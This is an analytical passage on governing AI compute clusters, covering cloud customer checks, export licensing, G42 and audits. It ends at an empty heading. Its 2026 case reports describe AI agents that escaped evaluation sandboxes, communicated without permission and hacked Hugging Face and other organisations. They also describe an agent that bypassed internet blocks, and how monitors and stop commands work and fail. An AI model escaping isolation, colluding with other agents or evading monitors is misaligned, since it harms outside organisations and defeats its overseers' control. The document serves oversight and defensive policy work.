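Cloud companies do have rules for such customers. AWS's acceptable use policy forbids illegal and harmful uses, and lets the company investigate suspected violations and remove offending content. AWS secures the buildings, hardware and underlying software, and customers are responsible for their own programs and data. New customers usually have to request a higher quota before they can rent many of the most powerful chips. Staff can then ask what the chips are for, although cloud companies use quotas mainly to manage capacity and prevent fraud.

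These checks work best when misuse affects someone other than the customer. The owner of a website attacked from a rented machine can complain, and the cloud company can trace the machine's address to an account. Nobody outside would notice that a model had lost its safeguards during training, because the loss produces no unusual traffic or unpaid bill. A cloud company could still offer a standard safety test for customers to run themselves, and ask its largest customers for the results.

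### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It drew on two presidential orders. One, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American machines. The other, the 2023 order on AI, called for reports when foreigners used such machines to train powerful models.

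The proposal would require each company to write a customer identification programme, collect details such as customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and check that customers were who they claimed to be. The company would have to ask all its customers to find out which were foreign. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to do similar checks.

If a company knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious hacking, the proposal would also require it to report what it knew about the customer and the training run to the department within 15 days. The company would not have to test the model, and the proposal did not give it a new way to inspect a customer's job.

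The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order, from his first term, still supported the identity checks. Because no cloud company had to follow the proposal during that time, no figures exist on how many false identities it exposed, how many training runs companies reported, or what the checks cost.

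Even a finished rule would have dealt with only part of the problem. Verifying a passport or company registration can stop a banned buyer who uses a false name, but it does little to stop a genuine customer from weakening a model by accident, as the insurance company might.

### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land on which companies could build very large AI data centres at their own expense. In return, the companies would have to meet security requirements and help evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. The goal was to have the centres working by the end of 2027.

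This resembled the argument for early design, because the government would have written the conditions into its agreements before construction began. The conditions would also have been attached to the site, so a developer could not have avoided them by relabeling its project.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, when he signed a new one meant to speed up permits for data centres. The new order kept the idea of using federal land but dropped the conditions on evaluating models. The Department of Energy had listed 16 possible sites in April and selected four in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

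Officials had started to look for land, but no company built or ran a data centre under Biden's order during its six months in force. The order therefore provides no evidence that its security or evaluation conditions would have worked. It does show that conditions in an executive order may end before the building they are meant to govern is finished. A lease would probably have been harder to change, but the government never signed one.

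### Renting chips from abroad

American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to use the same chips over the internet in a data centre elsewhere. Members of Congress have tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled technology, much as it does for physical exports.

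The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 that lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed another in January 2026, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval, so the vote created no duties for cloud companies.

The department already had some narrower powers. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A company that rents out bare machines and avoids asking about their purpose will seldom know this, which is one reason a licensing rule would also need identity checks.

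### The controlled environment at G42

The arrangement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, went further in practice than the other measures. American officials worried that China could obtain advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates or the models running on them. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that committed them to rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

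G42 then built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled part of its operations for American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The American government could set these conditions because G42 needed the chips and could not buy them without its permission.

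An export licence is a stronger tool than a promise about future models because the government can refuse the next shipment if a company breaks the terms. This threat gives the government influence while the data centre is growing. It weakens once the company has all the chips it wants, although the company will eventually need spare parts and newer hardware.

The November approval indicates that American officials were satisfied with G42's preparations. It is only indirect evidence that the controls work, because officials also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve the sale. The two governments and the companies have not published the full terms. To judge whether the controls work, an outsider would need inspection reports comparing the number of chips delivered with the number in place, and records of the customers G42 refused and any unauthorized access to the machines.

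The conditions officials have described also mainly concern who can access the technology, rather than what the models trained there can do.

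## Case reports from company research clusters in 2026

The conditions G42 accepted mainly concern which people and companies may use the machines. On OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026, the staff who started the jobs had permission to run them, but the AI models inside those jobs went beyond their limits. Several controls that could have caught this did not cover that kind of job.

### The July incident

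OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, with many attempts running at once. Some agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release.

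The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own network on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

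Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

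OpenAI investigated the incident with help from the security company CrowdStrike and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the warning signs of May and June and OpenAI's response after 13 July. Most of the public evidence about missing controls therefore comes from OpenAI.

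### Which jobs the controls covered

OpenAI had tested the isolated machines on which the agents worked. These machines had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software to many jobs. Weaknesses in that service let the agents get out.

OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning in many of the largest reinforcement learning runs and in most of the coding work that employees gave to models, but it did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI later applied its newer monitoring system to records of the incident and concluded that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The test favors the newer system, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, but it does show that the records contained the signs needed to raise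 an alert.

The evaluations also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later test on the same set of hacking tasks, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. However, evaluators have a reason to remove such safeguards when they want to measure the most a model can do. The evaluations were therefore among the riskiest jobs on the cluster, and they needed closer monitoring than other jobs to make up for the safeguards the evaluators had switched off.

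The tasks added to the danger. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents most involved also used an unusually large amount of computing for reasoning. A limit on computing per attempt, like the time limits schedulers already enforce, might have ended many of these attempts earlier. It would also have cut short some honest attempts at hard problems, so evaluators would need a way to request more computing.

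In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident because heavy agent activity had brought down the shared software service. It closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen, and agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

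| Control | Coverage before the incident | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Test machines, with access to a shared internal service | Stricter isolation for code that models write; whole cluster cut off from the internet |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Many large training runs and most internal coding work | All use of frontier models on the research cluster |
| Safeguards from public products | Released models | Classifiers against misuse also apply when employees use a model outside the research environment |
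| Response to warnings | Knowledge split between teams | Clearer rules on whom to tell, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |

### What OpenAI suspended and changed in the summer

OpenAI first deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it, according to its running account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). This protected against that one model, but other models on the same cluster could have used the same weaknesses.

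OpenAI also suspended research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed them one at a time. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but on 18 August, four weeks after the suspension began, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stricter environments. The company prioritized safety and alignment research in the queue.

Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring to more jobs. It also removed some shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent high privileges.

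The new monitoring uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard. This saves computing because the larger systems examine only a small part of the output.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds overhead equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors. If monitored inference made up 30 per cent of a cluster's work, for example, the overhead would equal 6 per cent of the cluster's work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. The company does not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

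The resources needed for monitoring would also differ greatly between jobs. In the main Apertus training run, the model learned from stored text and had no tools, so this kind of monitor would have had almost nothing to check. Reinforcement learning takes far more resources to monitor because the model produces so many attempts.

A known weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning is that it may not match what drives the model's behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The system also uses evidence from detectors of internal activity and the review of actions, but OpenAI has not published error rates for the whole system.

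### The September incident and the 11-day halt

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. After one successful test question, it sent 18 more. The direct harm appears to have been small, but the run was meant to have no live internet access.

This time a monitor was in place. It detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as writing that this led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

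OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach it, and monitoring detected this. The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also abandoned training of that particular model, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

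Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Before then, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the improved environment and repaired the weaknesses the agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

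Comparing the two incidents gives some evidence that the August changes helped. In the first, about seven weeks passed between the early observations and the alert that led to a full investigation. In the second, a monitor found the problem within 15 minutes. The incidents differed in the model, the task and the number of agents, so OpenAI cannot credit the whole improvement to monitoring. But it had extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, and the September alert came from that monitoring, although the stop failed.

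### How long a stop can take

Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both periods are used in full, a model could continue for 60 minutes after detection, plus the time needed to carry out the stop.

OpenAI announced Control Room, its 35-second stop command, on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

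1. A researcher's program registers a job and receives an identification number. A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the shared software that runs the models.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as ended, and the engine refuses its later requests.

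The 35-second delay occurs because the engine caches a recent permission instead of checking with Control Room for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

With Control Room, the August rules allow 60 minutes and 35 seconds from detection to the last output. If the monitor sends the order as soon as it detects a problem, the delay is 35 seconds, about one hundredth as long. As a rough comparison, if the 17,000 events recorded in the July attack were spread evenly over 48 hours, there were about 354 an hour, or three to four every 35 seconds.

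| Case | Detection to stop order | Order to last output | Total | Events at the July rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August rules at their limits, with Control Room | 60 minutes | 35 seconds | 60 minutes 35 seconds | About 360 |
| The incident of 20 September | Stopped by hand | Stopped by hand | About 2 hours 33 minutes | About 900 |
| Automatic order on detection, with Control Room | None | 35 seconds | 35 seconds | About 3 |

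These delays are measured from detection. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to detect a problem, each delay is effectively 15 minutes longer, and if it never detects the problem, the speed of the stop doesn't matter. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the order reaches Control Room.

An automatic stop on every alert would bring back the false-alarm problem. By November, OpenAI had set a narrower condition, under which the system calls the security team and stops the work if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This is a good trigger because no job on a cluster without live internet access has a legitimate reason to reach the internet. Staff can still judge the alerts that depend on interpreting a model's reasoning.

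OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because every job has to use the engine and it has fewer paths, while research programs are numerous and change often. This makes Control Room a fully built-in control, although OpenAI added it years after the cluster came into use.

A stopped job gets no further output from the model, but it may continue to run ordinary code. A command the agent issued before the stop might therefore still finish, and the operator may also need to cancel the job in the scheduler. Each stop order applies to one identification number, so if agents in several jobs were cooperating, as agents from separate evaluations did in July, the operator would have to identify and stop each job.

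If Control Room fails, the engine refuses requests until the service returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule first covered frontier research and would extend to other jobs within days. The rule prevents an attacker from escaping control by disabling the service, but it also means that a fault in the service can interrupt research across the cluster. OpenAI has not published an independent test of the 35-second stopping time, the number of jobs stopped, or the number stopped by mistake.

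A public cluster could not copy OpenAI's method directly. On Alps, researchers bring their own software, including the software that generates a model's output, so CSCS has no shared inference engine in which to place the check. The closest CSCS can come is to cancel the whole job through the scheduler. An operator that runs the models for its customers, as on a managed training service, could use the method.

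### Training without the live internet

OpenAI announced a broader change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, saying it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. The agents can still use browsers and search tools, but only on an indexed collection of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said how it will decide.

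Even a disconnected cluster needs some links to other systems. After July, OpenAI reduced its connections but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs). Its own attack tests found weaknesses in almost every one of these services that gave agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network rules. The finding shows that logging can conflict with isolation. Logging helps an operator see what a job has done, but agents can attack any logging service the job can reach.

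People who knew OpenAI's cluster had expected that disconnecting it from the internet would be burdensome. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that training uses many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

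OpenAI's stored copy of the web partly avoids that problem, because agents can practise searching without contacting real sites. But the copy goes out of date and cannot respond to an agent as a live service would, so a model's behaviour in training may be a weaker guide to how it will behave later. 日本時事新聞 reports that once a model passes the review for internal use, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Cutting off the research cluster therefore does not remove the risk from the company as a whole.

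### Incidents at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had a similar problem in its own testing. On 30 July it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

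When an evaluation's boundary is misconfigured, unlike in the July incident at OpenAI, a model may reach a real system without having to defeat any control, and may treat that system as part of the exercise. Stronger isolation software is of little use if nobody has switched it on. A platform could test the settings before each job by trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment, and refuse the job if the attempt succeeds. This test would catch only the routes it tries, and in September the agent found another route when the direct one was closed.

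In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In October it began to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar change. Like OpenAI, Anthropic interrupted ongoing work to change its controls. It has given no figure for the computing or staff time this took.

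There is little evidence about Google. Engadget includes the company in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour but gives no details, so it does not show whether a misconfigured evaluation was also the cause at Google.

One possible common cause is a shared contractor. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that other incidents, which involved Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, were separate from the one in July. This does not establish that Irregular ran the faulty tests at Anthropic, had any part in Google's case, or caused any of the problems.

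A shared testing service can nevertheless expose several companies at once. A contractor may build one test environment and run many developers' models in it. If its engineers leave a route to real systems open, every model tested there meets the same opening. Suppose that four developers each build an environment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of such a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the results compare as follows:

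| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is exposed | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are exposed | About 0.0006% | 5% |
| Average number of developers exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing a contractor reduces the chance that anything goes wrong, but a single mistake affects every customer. One repair also protects them all, provided the contractor tells them promptly. A more experienced contractor might make fewer mistakes than four separate teams, which would favour sharing.

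Each organisation may also wrongly assume that the other is handling a safety task. The developer may assume that the contractor has blocked outside traffic, while the contractor assumes that the developer is monitoring its own model. A contract could assign each task and name who may stop the test. The developer could also refuse to supply model output until it has checked the contractor's settings. If the model stays on the developer's machines and the contractor reaches it over the internet, a stop command in the inference engine would work even if the contractor's own controls failed.

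### What the late changes cost

OpenAI says the summer's work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two pauses within about ten weeks support this. OpenAI went two weeks without reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, and then 11 days without training or tool use for the most capable ones. The pauses covered partly different work, so adding them together would overstate the loss.

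The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after 7 August, when OpenAI moved its Astra models to stricter environments, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the computing in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The main setback that week was a delay to the most advanced model. But a university team whose allocation expires on a fixed date might have no other work ready and could lose the time altogether.

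Several of the burdens have little to do with timing. If OpenAI had installed the system on the day the cluster opened, it would still have had the 20 per cent monitoring overhead and the work of maintaining a stored copy of the web, and for longer. The delay added the interruptions, the work of moving existing jobs, and the harm to outsiders before the controls were ready. OpenAI has published no figures that separate the effects of the delay from the rest.

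The cases support some premises of the argument for early design better than others. OpenAI had to examine its workloads one at a time, which is good evidence that jobs had come to depend on the existing network paths and services. Monitoring was uneven even within one company that had a working monitor and knew its models were good at hacking. The evidence is weaker for the second premise, that late changes interrupt work more than early ones, because no comparable cluster had these controls from the start. Nearly all the figures also come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it acted firmly and that its research remained productive.

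An operator that designed its controls in 2024 might also have prepared for the wrong danger. OpenAI's research cluster already blocked outgoing traffic then, mainly to stop people from stealing model weights. Its designers would have needed to foresee that agents in separate evaluations would cooperate and attack a shared service. The need to stop any job quickly was easier to foresee. OpenAI was able to add a command for this later, announcing Control Room seven weeks after the September run failed to stop, but until then it had to rely on a person shutting the run down by hand.

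## Reviews of company policies and outside audits

Nearly everything outsiders know about OpenAI's research cluster comes from OpenAI. To rely less on a company's own account, outsiders can compare its published policies with those of other companies, or examine records inside the company. Comparing policies takes little work and covers many companies, but it shows only what those companies have promised.

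### What twelve companies have promised

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies, and the edition of December 2025 covers 12. METR read each company's policy and recorded which of nine common elements it contains. Five of them bear directly on testing, security and stopping:

| Element | Policies that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
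| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements.

The counts do not show how strong each commitment is. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had firmer commitments to pause than the current version 3.0, but a yes-or-no count could record both as having conditions for halting. The policies also provide little information about what happens on a shared cloud. Amazon's framework sets safeguards for Amazon's own frontier models, so it would not cover a model that a customer trains on AWS.

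Two other reviews from December 2025 gave scores. SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, and they scored between 8 and 35 per cent. It found that companies generally did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. This is compatible with METR's count, because a policy can promise a halt without saying which test result would cause one.

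The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, looked at companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades around D. Neither review included an inspection of a computing cluster, and both came before the incidents of 2026.

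A company's practice can be weaker or stricter than its written policy. In July 2026, OpenAI's policy included every element on METR's list, but the company's monitoring did not cover the evaluations from which the agents escaped. Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause, yet on 30 November it announced that it would delay the start of training for its newest model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a specific incident.

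California's Senate Bill 53 gives some of the promises legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But regulators can rarely detect a broken promise about testing during training unless someone sees what happens inside the company.

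### What an auditor of a cluster would need to see

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. On a shared cluster, an auditor could check this coverage using four kinds of record.

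Access records show who could read checkpoints, change the monitoring software or approve exceptions, and who did so. The auditor could compare these records with the list of current staff and projects to find accounts that should have been closed.

The auditor also needs to know what share of jobs the logging covers, and can check this by comparing the scheduler's list of all jobs with the monitoring system's list. Suppose a cluster ran 10,000 jobs in a month and monitored 9,800 of them, or 98 per cent. If the other 200 were hacking evaluations that used 15 per cent of the GPU hours, monitoring would cover 85 per cent of GPU hours and none of the riskiest kind of work. OpenAI had a gap of this sort before July, so a single percentage could have been misleadingly reassuring.

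An auditor can check the operator's figures against a random sample of jobs. If 60 randomly chosen jobs all have complete logs, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of all jobs lack them. But if 1 job in 100 had no log, a sample of that size would have a 55 per cent chance of missing the problem. The auditor should check every job in a small group of risky ones.

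In a stop drill, someone orders a real job to stop and records how long it keeps producing output. The auditor should choose some of the jobs and times without warning, and see all the results, including slow and failed drills. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Drills might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before the September incident.

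The fourth kind of record is the history of evaluation gates. If an operator reports 40 passes and no failures, an outsider can't tell whether the models were safe, the tests were easy or the projects kept trying until they passed. The auditor needs a record of every attempt, the pass mark that applied at the time, and the name of anyone who overruled a failure. Attestation could confirm which test ran on which checkpoint, but only for tests that somebody submitted.

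A public research centre could publish totals for all four without revealing a tenant's code or weights. A company has more information to keep from competitors, so its auditors may have to work on its premises.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By December, both companies had admitted outside evaluators, but on rather different terms.

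Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. The six evaluators have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Staff can talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are designed.

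METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove information in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

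In November METR reported, based on internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report is modest evidence of METR's independence, because a company facing calls to slow down has little reason to want that finding published. The report does not cover the controls on Anthropic's cluster.

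Six people also have a lot to read. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects the evaluators to leave some material unexamined. Choosing the material at random would at least stop the company from steering them towards its best work.

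OpenAI began with a small trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, which OpenAI later said it had fixed in its production safeguards.

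The trial is evidence that even two outsiders working for three weeks can find faults a company has missed. It also had limits. METR and Redwood did not verify the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have separate tasks, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

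- Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and asks whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It receives selected models, training data, and records of flagged behaviour and interventions.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training.
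- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers can't interpret a report that found nothing wrong without knowing what the assessor could not see.

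NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

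The restriction on whom assessors may speak to could directly affect an audit of a cluster. Before the July attack, staff on different teams at OpenAI had different parts of the warning. An assessor who spoke only to approved people might have missed one or both parts.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet the September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, and left Altman's stronger promise unmentioned. Both companies' schemes are still voluntary, so either company could end its scheme or narrow the access.

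### What governments can examine

Illinois law requires annual audits starting in 2028, so nobody can judge the law by its results before then. How useful the audits are will depend largely on whether auditors choose which records to see or accept a selection from the company, and on whether their reports include failed tests.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and call on a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Evaluators may get access to the model through an ordinary software interface, or to its source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

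These powers apply to a model's developer and would not cover a university that only runs the machines, although the university's records might be the best evidence of what a tenant had done. The Commission could ask the developer for test results and logs, but the law does not give it a permanent team inside a company like the one Anthropic has given METR.

US President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified assessment of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to it before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

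The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake, and because there are no published criteria for choosing the trusted partners. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as those of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to assess the models. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision.

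Such assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A separate assessor would make errors in the classified test less likely. But the test would still take place close to release, which by Apollo's argument is too late for failures during training.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that America's civilian AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

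Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Without published results, neither side can cite the centre's work as evidence, and outsiders cannot compare its findings with what companies say about their own models.

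The arrangements in use in the United States provide only part of what an auditor of a cluster would need:

| Record | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Classified American testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access to what | Possible through internal tools | Not in OpenAI's list of resources | Outside its purpose |
| Share of jobs monitored | Possible through tools and staff | METR studies monitoring, mainly on one large run | Outside its purpose |
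| Results of stop drills | Not a stated subject | Apollo sees records of interventions, which are not drills | Outside its purpose |
| Failed and passed gates | METR may report on incidents and safety practices | Assessors see checkpoints and evaluation data | Tests for one kind of ability |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to allowing an outside measurement of coverage or stopping time, because its team can follow a question from one internal system to another. But a figure for either would be published only if METR chose to investigate it.

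### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

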